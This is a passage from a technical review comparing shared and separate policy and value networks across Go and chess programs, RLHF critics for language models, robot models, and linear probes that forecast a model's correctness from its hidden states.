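A stronger policy did not always come with a better evaluator. AlphaGo Zero's larger network, which trained for 40 days instead of 3, predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the smaller network (51.3% against 49.0%), but its error in predicting the results of their games was slightly higher (0.180 against 0.177). Human mistakes later in the game limit how well any network can predict these results, which may hide some improvement in the evaluator.

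*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) repeats the architectural comparison on a 9-by-9 Go board. The program trains without search. A head predicts the action value $Q(s,a)$ of every move, and the policy trains towards a target computed from those predictions. The table gives win rates against a fixed opponent.

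| Positions simulated in training | Shared trunk, two heads | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 53% | 61% |
| 400 million | 80% | 85% |
| 600 million | 85% | 87% |
| 800 million | 89% | 89% |

Given equal experience, separate networks learned faster at first but then lost their lead, and they took about twice as much computing time. For equal computing time, the shared network was ahead, at 80% against 61% and later 89% against 85%. Sharing therefore helped by saving computation, and there was no sign of the better features that Silver and colleagues describe. Ota and colleagues measured only playing strength, so their results don't show whether sharing made the action-value head more or less accurate.

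They also tried deriving the policy and the action values from a single head, which did much worse. Xiao and colleagues had found the opposite on two Atari games, where a separate action-value head was the worst arrangement. The Go result, at least, doesn't support designing an evaluator to agree with the policy.

### Why sharing may suit board games better

In a search program, unlike in an actor-critic agent, the evaluator largely determines the moves. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that replacing AlphaZero's value head with a random function would make its play almost random, while replacing the policy head with equal probabilities would weaken its play only somewhat. Sharing a network between the two heads made AlphaGo Zero a little less accurate at predicting moves but more accurate at predicting results, which is a worthwhile trade-off for a program that searches.

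The two heads also have more closely related tasks. The policy head is trained on visit counts, which depend on the value head's evaluations of later positions. A win in Go is worth 1 whether it takes 50 moves or 150, so the value head doesn't need the length of the game. In Ninja, the critic needed the length of each level, which was no use to the policy, whereas Go has no hidden levels.

Data probably matters too. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, whereas the Procgen agents that memorised their levels trained on only 200. The amateur Go games show that memorisation can still happen in board games when varied results are scarce.

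### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's trunk

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined what the shared features contain. They scored about 100,000 positions from human games for various chess concepts. The scores for threats, king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The researchers also wrote 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then fitted sparse linear probes to predict each score from the 16,384 numbers that each layer outputs, and repeated this for many versions of the network saved during training.

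As controls, the researchers fitted the same probes to the raw input and to random targets. Many concepts were easier to predict from the trunk's features than from the raw board, so the trunk had made them easier for a linear probe to read. Many concepts became readable at about the same time, early in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results.

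McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value head's output from the concepts. Early in training, material (which pieces each side has left) was the main predictor. King safety and mobility became important only later. The value head may have been slow to use features that the trunk already had, or the trunk may have needed more training to learn them.

Both losses trained the trunk, so the study can't show which concepts came from learning to choose moves. The probes also measure only correlation, not whether either head uses a concept.

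### Measuring disagreement with the value head

The two heads can contradict each other because nothing in the loss requires them to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, measured this in small games whose correct values are known. They turned the value head into a policy by looking one move ahead. If move $a$ leads to position $s'_a$, then

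$$\pi_v(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}$$

Their measure of misalignment is the KL divergence from $\pi_v$ to the search policy $\pi_p$, the distribution of visits after a search:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p\,\|\,\pi_v)=\sum_a \pi_p(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_p(a\mid s)}{\pi_v(a\mid s)}$$

In ordinary tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero played perfectly, but its value head was badly wrong on some positions, mostly ones it had rarely or never visited in training. In some of these positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. Anyone relying on the value head to judge positions could not have detected these errors from the program's results.

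The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, takes some moves in the training games from $\pi_v$ instead of the search, so the program has to play out moves favoured by its value estimates. It also adds a rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy of each position to the training data, choosing the copy whose predicted value differs most from the original's. Over all tic-tac-toe positions, VISA-VIS halved the misalignment and cut the average value error on poorly covered positions from 1.44 to 0.64, where the largest possible error is 4.

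In two larger games, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play its least-preferred moves to reach unusual endgames and kept the positions where the value error was above 1.

| Game | Unusual positions | Value error, AlphaZero | Value error, VISA-VIS | Misalignment, AlphaZero | Misalignment, VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.975 | 0.425 |

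These figures come from positions selected because AlphaZero misjudged them, so they provide little evidence of how often it errs. The misalignment score also overstates the conflict between the heads. Suppose one of seven Connect Four moves wins, the other six lose, and the value head rates all of them perfectly. Then $\pi_v$ gives the winning move a probability of only 55%, and a search that puts every visit on that move gets a score of 0.59. If all seven moves lead to a draw and the search puts every visit on one of them, the score is 1.95. This may be part of the reason that a version of AlphaZero trained from random starting positions had even higher misalignment in tic-tac-toe, despite very accurate values.

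In addition, $\pi_p$ comes from the search, not directly from the policy head. Near the end of a game, the search can reach finished games and use their actual results instead of a prediction from either head. Some of the measured disagreement is therefore between the value head and those results. Comparing the raw policy head with the value head would isolate the conflict between the heads. There is some evidence that the policy head itself improved. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), the VISA-VIS policy played better than AlphaZero's when neither used search.

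### Chess puzzles that both heads get wrong

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program trained like AlphaZero. Its network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the features from each layer through the final policy head to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer put the winning move first but the final output did not. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves.

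On puzzles the network failed to solve, the trunk had still computed much of the solution. Probes could predict the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved. Removing a single connection that carries information back from the third move to the first often made the correct move less likely, so the network was using this information. Shifting late-layer features away from emphasizing the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

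The value head had the same weakness at the puzzle position. These are its average predictions for the player to move:

| | Puzzles where the solution was lost | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Draw | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Loss | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Win, after the solution has been played | 75.6% | 88.6% |

In 97.0% of the lost puzzles, the value head rated the position after the solution move higher than the one after the network's chosen move. So the same small head that failed to detect the win could have corrected the policy if it had been applied one move later.

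Sandmann and colleagues also averaged the value head's predictions after every legal move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities. This gave a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% that the value head predicted directly, so the value head's forecast was consistent with the policy's mistake. But the value head trains on games played with search, and the search used in training put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move in these puzzles, so 21.6% was much too low as a forecast of those games.

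The final layer seems to be a large part of the problem, since the network still solved 63.4% of the lost puzzles just before that layer's last computation. Both heads read the features after that computation. A value head attached to an earlier layer might do better on such positions, although the final layer improves the network's play overall.

### Blind spots in Go programs

Search does not always correct errors like these. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to find the weaknesses of KataGo, a superhuman Go program with a policy head and a value head. The opponent gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. The attack worked even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several other superhuman programs without a computer's help.

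Losing after such a long search implies that the value head was wrong as well as the policy head. If the value head had rated the positions leading to the capture as bad, the search would have avoided them, as in the sacrifice example.

KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training data, but new versions of the attack still succeeded. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), one retrained attacker won 65% of its games against a defended KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. Another won 56% against a later version that searched 65,536. The lower win rates suggest the extra training helped, but it evidently did not teach the network a general way to judge ring-shaped groups, which humans can handle easily.

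A shared trunk could cause such a joint failure. If its features misrepresent whether the ring is safe, both heads receive the same wrong information. But separate networks trained on the same games might fail too, because the same positions would be rare in training for both. The attack also succeeds against other programs, which have their own weights, and this points towards the second explanation. So does the 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe experiment, in which three separately trained networks all misjudged more than 10,000 positions.

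Neither result rules out an additional effect of sharing, because each network in the tic-tac-toe experiment had a trunk shared by its policy and value heads. A direct test would train a combined network and a separate pair of policy and value networks on the same Go games, then compare how often the policy and value errors coincide on ring-shaped groups. If they coincided just as often in the separate pair, using different training positions for an evaluator would matter more than giving it its own trunk.

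## Experiments with shared and separate critics in large pretrained models

The networks in the Go and video-game experiments started with random weights, so they had to learn every feature from the policy and value losses. A language model or robot model usually has many useful features in its trunk before reinforcement learning begins. This gives an evaluator head much more to reuse, but a poorly trained head can also damage those features.

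Pretraining also changes what a comparison with a separate critic measures, because developers can start both designs from the same pretrained weights. A shared trunk can then add only the features that the policy learns after that point. If reinforcement learning changes the pretrained features only slightly, sharing may save a lot of memory without making the evaluator much more accurate.

### Early results with language models

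In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on human choices between pairs of summaries, then used PPO to train the policy to score highly on it. The policy got clearly more reward when the critic had its own weights than when the two shared a network. They say that separate weights prevent the critic's updates from partly destroying the pretrained policy early in training.

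Separate weights also allowed Stiennon and colleagues to start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which had already learned to score finished summaries. A shared critic can't start this way unless the policy also starts from the reward model's trunk. The better result may therefore come from the critic's initialization as much as from the lack of interference. The experiment also measured the policy's reward, not the critic's accuracy.

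Some early evidence suggests that an evaluator benefits from what a policy has learned. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the verifier is a separate language model with a small extra output that predicts, at every token, whether a solution is correct. It trains on the sum of two losses, one for judging solutions and one for predicting text. Starting the verifier from the generator, a pretrained model fine-tuned to write solutions, worked slightly better than starting it from the pretrained model itself. The researchers suspect that familiarity with the generator's style helps the verifier score solutions.

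Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, compared shared and separate training without giving either critic a head start. They began with one language model that had two heads, one for the next token and one for a reward score, and trained both on human preference data. For the PPO stage they used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. One version had separate LoRA weights for the actor and the critic. The other used a single set for both. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers, which gave these win rates for Llama 7B:

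| Task | One set of LoRA weights | Two sets |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| General assistant | 52.1% | 51.0% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| StackExchange questions | 40.4% | 55.4% |
| Average | 46.5% | 55.5% |

Two of the four tasks account for nearly all of the difference. On StackExchange, the model with a single set of LoRA weights learned to repeat its answers, but so did an ordinary LoRA system with a separate critic, so sharing can't be the only cause. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that combining the actor and critic makes PPO less stable. Limited capacity could also explain the result, because a single set has half as many trainable weights, and the policy and value losses compete for them as they did for the single feature in the theory section. Doubling the size of the shared set would test this. Combining the sets saved only about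 3 GB of memory out of 71.

Training one trunk on text and human preferences did no such harm to the 7-billion-weight model. Before PPO, the two-headed model had an average win rate of 48.50%, against 48.55% for a model trained only on text. The two-headed version of a smaller model, OPT with 1.3 billion weights, did worse, at 43.5% against 49.1%. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that the smaller trunk had too little capacity for both tasks, although OPT also belongs to a different model family.

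### A value head on a robot model

The best evidence for sharing comes from OpenVLA, a robot model built on a language model with 7 billion weights. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* describes training it with PPO to pick up an object and place it in a container. A value head on the shared trunk led to about the same reward as a critic with its own trunk. The separate critic made training 35% slower and raised memory use from 44.4 GB to 81.3 GB. The researchers ran each version only twice, so they could have missed a modest difference in reward.

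They also tested which of the trunk's hidden states the value head should read. OpenVLA outputs each movement as a short series of tokens, and the head worked best with the hidden state at the first of these. It did worse with the last token's hidden state and with all the hidden states joined together, even though the joined version includes the first. A likely reason is that the later positions have already processed part of the chosen action, so a value estimate made there would hide part of the action's advantage.

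OpenVLA and the single-set version of Llama had nearly the same setup, in which the actor and critic shared one set of LoRA weights, yet sharing caused no visible harm in the robot experiment. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason. The robot had a single type of task and its reward came from the task itself, while the language models were trained to maximize scores from a learned reward model. The robot's value head also had three layers instead of one.

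Training OpenVLA more than once on each batch of rollouts brought no gain, whereas critics in the Procgen games improved with many passes. A pretrained trunk may leave the critic with less to learn, which would explain the difference. But the OpenVLA experiment measured only reward, so we can't tell from it whether the critic was already accurate.

*ADAPT*, which guides robots through unlit factories using sound and depth measurements, combines a shared trunk with a stop-gradient. Its value head reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. It also receives the fraction of the 100-step limit that remains, which the policy doesn't get. This fraction matters because the same view of a corridor has a different value with 5 steps left than with 95. Because the value head receives it directly, the trunk doesn't have to learn it.

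ADAPT first trains only the value head, on rollouts from the unchanged policy. This *critic warm-up* lasts until the head's explained variance (roughly, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for) exceeds 0.5 for three updates in a row, or for 100 updates at most. A head that meets the variance threshold is using information from features that were not trained with a value loss, although some of its accuracy comes from the step count. The full system reached its target in 90.6% of trials in unfamiliar factories without background noise, but this result does not show how much the stop-gradient contributed.

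### Protecting a trunk from a new head

Robot models provide the clearest evidence that a new head can damage a pretrained trunk, though that head produces movements, not evaluations. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues studied robots controlled by a pretrained model of images and text. To produce fast, precise movements, developers attach a smaller network called an *action expert*, which starts with random weights. When its gradients reached the trunk, training slowed and the robot became worse at following instructions. In one demonstration, a robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of trash instead. The damage resembles the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues found in image networks.

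Freezing the trunk prevents this damage, but the robot's performance then fell to 0%. The pretraining data contained no robot movements, and its features evidently lacked something that the action expert needed. Driess and colleagues therefore kept training the trunk, but with a different loss. They converted each movement into a series of tokens and trained the trunk to predict these tokens as it would predict text. The action expert learned the same movements through a stop-gradient. In the notation of the first section, with $\eta$ for the trunk's weights and $\xi$ for the new head's,

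$$L = L_{\text{tokens}}(\eta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{movement}}\big(\text{sg}[z_\eta],\,\xi\big)$$

where $\text{sg}$ is the stop-gradient and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second loss. Driess and colleagues call this *knowledge insulation*.

| Training of the trunk | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradients from the action expert | Slower training, worse at following instructions |
| None (frozen trunk) | 0% performance |
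| Movement tokens, with no action expert | Fast training, but about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement |
| Movement tokens, with a detached action expert | Fast training, good instruction following and fast movement |

Later work supports the method. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) reports that the robot model π0.6 uses it and keeps its ability to follow instructions. The earlier model π0.5 kept much of this ability without a stop-gradient, after first being trained on movement tokens alone. Gradients from a new head may therefore do less harm once the trunk has adapted to the task. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still lists damage from untrained action experts as a problem across several types of robot model.

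As in the one-feature example in the theory section, a detached evaluator depends on another loss to put the facts it needs into the trunk, and the policy loss may leave some of them out. Driess and colleagues could train the trunk on the tokens in place of the blocked loss, because the tokens and the action expert's outputs describe the same movements. The closest equivalent for an evaluator would be to train the language model to predict outcomes as text and give the resulting features to a detached head. This would still change the trunk, but not through gradients from an untrained head.

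A detached head can also read from layers before the trunk's last. The action expert in *FineART* (2026), a model for two-armed robots, has 300 million weights and reads from every layer of the trunk through stop-gradients. An evaluator built this way could use information that appears in a middle layer but is gone by the last one, as happened with some chess solutions in Leela's network. It would need far more training examples than a linear head.

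### One language model as policy and critic

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a single language model as both policy and critic, with no separate value head. In its method, RARO, the model answers a question. It then receives a second prompt containing the question, its own answer and an expert's answer, and has to pick the expert's or declare a tie. The critic is rewarded for picking correctly and the policy for having its answer mistaken for the expert's, so the model learns to write answers that are hard to tell from an expert's.

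One experiment tested whether sharing weights between the policy and critic helped by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems. The model solved 41.3% of 635 test problems when the policy and critic shared weights and 39.4% when they were separate models, a difference of about 12 problems. Each percentage has a standard error of 1.9 points from the choice of test problems alone, and differences between training runs would add more variation. The result is therefore consistent with sharing having no effect.

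The critic's prompt contains the two final answers but not the reasoning that led to them, so sharing can help here only through the weights. Even a clear gain would therefore not have shown that the critic could use the policy's hidden states.

When Cai and colleagues had the critic judge without writing out its reasoning, it chose a tie every time and the policy stopped learning. Even with written reasoning, it chose a tie about 70% of the time. The critic received a reward of 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie, so choosing an answer had a higher expected reward than a tie only if it would be right more than 55% of the time. The model evidently didn't learn to reach that accuracy using only the computation before its first word. This is a discouraging sign for small evaluator heads, which also have to judge without further written reasoning. However, a value head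 that reads the hidden states from the original solution would have more information than this critic did.

Sharing weights alone did not keep the critic up to date with the policy. RARO takes half of the critic's training examples from answers the policy wrote earlier. Without these old examples, accuracy fell to 35.4%, and after about 300 training steps the critic's reward began to swing sharply. Cai and colleagues think the policy was returning to old ways of fooling the critic that it could no longer detect.

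The trained critic was still useful for choosing between answers. When it compared 16 attempts at each problem in a knockout tournament, the share of problems solved rose from 41.6% to 53.6%. This doesn't show that shared weights make a better critic, because the comparison with separate models measured only the accuracy of the policy's answers.

### Why a copied critic starts out so poor

A critic copied from a capable policy can begin with very inaccurate predictions. *T1* gives an extreme example from training a 122-billion-weight model to operate a computer terminal. The researchers tracked the explained variance of its separate critic, which starts with a new value head:

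$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat R - V)}{\text{Var}(\hat R)}$$

where $\hat R$ is the return and $V$ is the critic's prediction. A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic that outputs the same number everywhere scores 0. Without warm-up, T1's critic started at −33.6 and scored below zero in 30 of the 58 steps the researchers logged.

An untrained head can produce a score this low by itself. Suppose a value head reads 4,096 features, each varying independently with a variance of 1, and has random weights with a typical size of 0.02. Its outputs then have a standard deviation of about $0.02\times\sqrt{4096}=1.28$. If 5% of attempts succeed and the reward is 0 or 1, the returns have a variance of only $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$. The head's outputs have nothing to do with the returns, so

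$$\text{EV} \approx -\frac{1.28^2}{0.0475} \approx -34.5$$

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a very negative score doesn't mean the features lack information about the outcome. Even if one feature in the trunk indicated success perfectly, a random head would add its value to those of thousands of irrelevant features. A critic copied from the policy starts with the policy's features but without a head trained to predict the outcome from them.

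Warm-up gives the critic time to learn before its predictions affect the policy. Before the main T1 run, the researchers trained a critic for one pass through 14,601 tasks. They then loaded its weights into that run and used two batches of rollouts to adapt it to a different reward. The critic's explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

The two runs also used different tasks, rewards and starting weights, and only one reproduced the policy's internal routing during training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of warm-up. The type of reward alone could make a large difference. A success-or-failure reward varies little when success is rare, and the same prediction errors look worse when divided by that small variance.

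The improvement also doesn't show how much knowledge the policy's features contained at the start. T1's warm-up trains the whole critic, including its trunk, so the value loss could have created the necessary features. ADAPT's version gives better evidence because it trains only the head. Choi and colleagues' linear probe gives more direct evidence because it uses the policy's own hidden states instead of a separate critic network.

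High explained variance can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose that attempts at half of the tasks earn 0.1 on average and attempts at the other half earn 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.15 among attempts at the same task. The difference between tasks contributes a variance of 0.09, and the difference between attempts contributes 0.0225. A critic that outputs only the average for each task would score

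$$1-\frac{0.0225}{0.09+0.0225}=0.8$$

even though it could not tell a good attempt from a bad one. T1 is vulnerable to this because its reward is the number of automated checks that an attempt passes, divided by 20. The number of checks ranges from a few to about 35, so a critic could predict much of the variation by estimating how many checks a task is likely to have. An evaluator that has to catch a bad plan needs to predict the differences between attempts at the same task.

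A better critic did not lead to a better policy in T1's preliminary experiments either. In a model with 27 billion weights, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the actor's increased the explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat. The researchers concluded that the tasks and the reward were limiting the policy, since many hard tasks gave no credit for partial progress.

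### Whether critics detect a wrong step

In long mathematical solutions, a useful evaluator should lower its estimate when the model makes a mistake. *VinePPO* (2024) compared PPO's critic with a method that uses no critic. From a given point in a solution, the method samples several continuations from the policy and counts how many reach the right answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, these estimates had smaller errors than the critic's predictions. Yet the critic's explained variance was close to 1, which again suggests that this measure can be high even when the critic makes important errors.

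In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether critics follow the progress of a solution. They sampled continuations to estimate the policy's chance of success at several points in each response, then checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as this estimate between neighbouring points. The directions matched 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, compared with 50% for guessing. In one solution, the policy correctly wrote that $\sin^2 x=0$ and then wrongly claimed that the only solution was $x=0$. Its estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

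The critic has difficulty even when it doesn't have to keep up with a changing policy. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained new critics, a standard critic still predicted the direction of change correctly only 50.5% of the time. Some of the true changes are probably too small to measure reliably, which limits how well any critic could score, but leaving out the noisiest comparisons raised the figure only to 51.2%.

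Their alternative makes the critic predict changes instead of a new value at each token. By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability in successful responses to its probability in unsuccessful ones. If the odds are even and the next token is three times as likely in successful responses, the chance of success rises from 50% to 75%. The new critic therefore adds up one learned number per token and converts the total to a probability:

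$$V_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $f(s_i)$ is the critic's output at token $i$. With the policy fixed, it predicted the direction of change 52.7% of the time, or 53.9% without the noisiest comparisons. When Wang and colleagues used it to train policies, average scores on reasoning benchmarks rose by 7.0 points for a model with 4 billion weights and by 8.4 points for one with 8 billion, compared with ordinary PPO.

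The training targets may explain much of the problem, because every token in a response has the same target, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A critic can reduce its loss considerably by recognising which problems are hard, but the targets don't directly indicate which step caused a failure. In the $\sin^2 x$ example, the trunk may have represented the mistake without the value head learning to use it, or the model may not have detected the mistake at all, and the critic's error is the same in both cases.

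## Probing studies: what can be read from a frozen policy

Researchers can fit a probe to a frozen model's hidden states to find out whether a critic's mistake comes from its head or from the features below it. A linear probe has the same form as a linear evaluator head behind a stop-gradient, except that the policy beneath it is no longer being trained.

### How researchers fit and test a probe

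Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest procedures:

1. Give a language model a question and record its hidden state at the last token of the question, before it writes anything.
2. Let the model answer, compare the answer with the correct one, and label the hidden state "right" or "wrong".
3. Repeat this for thousands of questions and set some of them aside for testing.
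4. On the remaining questions, compute the average hidden state for right answers, $\mu_R$, and for wrong answers, $\mu_W$.
5. Score each test question by how far its hidden state $h$ lies along the line from $\mu_W$ to $\mu_R$, then compute the AUROC.

With $w=\mu_R-\mu_W$ and $\mu$ halfway between the two averages, the score is

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\|w\|}$$

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, averaging $(3,1)$ for right answers and $(1,1)$ for wrong ones. The difference between the averages is $w=(2,0)$, and their midpoint is $\mu=(2,1)$. A new state of $(2.5,4)$ lies 0.5 past the midpoint in the direction of $w$, so it is slightly on the right-answer side. Its second number has no effect because the two averages don't differ there.

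Most other studies find $w$ by logistic regression. All of them also have to choose a layer, and choosing the one that does best on the test questions would inflate the result. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions just for this choice. The best layers were usually between the middle and the end of the network.

The kind of evaluator a probe resembles depends on which token it reads. At the end of the question, it can only forecast success, as a critic does at the start of a rollout, but after a finished answer it can check that answer, as a verifier does.

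A high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain usable information about correctness, in Xu and colleagues' sense, but not that the model uses it. The information also may not concern the model's own reasoning, since hidden states reflect the length and topic of the prompt, which may predict success on their own. A low AUROC doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be at another layer or position, or in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

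### Ways a probe can score well for the wrong reasons

Test questions can leak into the training data. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that this inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model. Each question had produced several examples, and a random split put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Keeping all examples from the same question in one set prevents this.

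The answer can also leak into the text the probe covers. Kirin's earlier tests on logic puzzles used everything the model wrote before its final-answer line. An audit of 1,557 answers found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one.

A *control task* measures how well the same kind of probe does when the labels no longer contain the information of interest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this idea from Hewitt and Liang (2019). Its probes predict success from hidden states at different positions in a chain of reasoning, so they could score well just by recognising the position and predicting the average success rate there. In the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept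 each position's success rate but made individual outcomes random. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so position alone does not explain their scores.

Researchers also compare probes with predictions from simple facts, such as prompt length or the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted with an AUROC of 0.657 whether a model's code would pass its tests. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt reached 0.881.

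The difficulty of the question is harder to rule out. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how it affects AUROC. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect attempt, and let $\lambda$ be the fraction of pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

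Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy question and one of ten right on a hard one. A probe scores every attempt at the easy question 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. There are 100 ways to pair a right attempt with a wrong one. In 18 of these pairs, both attempts are at the same question, so their scores tie and the pair counts as half. The probe ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly. Its pooled AUROC is therefore $(9+81)/100=0.90$, although it doesn't separate right attempts from wrong ones on either question. If a study has only one attempt per question, its AUROC includes no comparisons within a question, so $\lambda$ is zero.

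Real data can behave similarly. Bulut took 192,315 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was correct from the success of other attempts at the same problem. This method ignores the solution itself, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes. Bulut then reconstructed one of those probes, which uses hidden states from the first four tokens of a solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, which is chance level, among solutions to the same problem. Only 22 problems had enough correct and incorrect solutions for the second test.

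A probe that detects only difficulty could still help decide which tasks to give a model, but not choose between two plans for the same task.

### Forecasts from the question alone

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a value head to predict, at the question's last token, the share that were correct.

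Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, so this was not a probe of a frozen policy. The training could have created the features the head needed. The table gives AUROC for their largest model, which has 52 billion weights.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
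| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The head trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well but did much worse on the other new tasks. Training on a wider range of tasks improved results even on word problems, which neither training set included.

The predictions also depended on information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer.

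Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the head's predictions only reflected how hard a question is for any model, using two models of the same size and design but different pretraining data. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46.3%, compared with 40.8% on questions that only B answered correctly. B's averages were 47.7% on the questions only B answered correctly and 40.9% on those only A did. The predictions were therefore partly specific to each model, but the gap was small, at about six points.

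In a second test, each model was trained to predict the other's successes. Predictions of B's successes were better when training started from B (an AUROC of 0.872, against 0.846 from A). The starting model made no difference to predictions of A's successes.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues kept the policy frozen and trained probes on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion weights, then tested the probes on other subjects. For comparison, they trained classifiers to predict each model's success from a separate model's numerical summary of the question. Each cell gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

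| Test questions | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On trivia, the text classifier outperformed the probe for five of the six models, so the probe's score there is weak evidence of anything internal. The probe's better transfer to other subjects is stronger evidence, but some of that advantage may come from the fitting method, because a difference between two averages is less able than logistic regression to fit the topics in the trivia questions.

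The probe did well on sums such as 5 plus 2 but failed on the word problems in GSM8K, so numbers were not the obstacle. These problems take several steps, which the model has not yet worked through when it reaches the end of the question. The direction that predicts success may also differ between datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well, but the directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another. A head trained on tasks that are easy to grade could therefore fail on harder tasks even if the hidden states contain the information it needs.

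These probes needed little data. Training on about 160 trivia questions gave fairly good results, and training on 2,560 worked as well as using the full set of 48,540. This agrees with the theoretical case for reusing a trained trunk.

Not every model has such a readable signal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the best of four predictors based on features of the prompt, such as its words and subject. The questions included obscure facts from before each model's training cutoff, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising recent events. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prompt-based predictor, which is within the noise.

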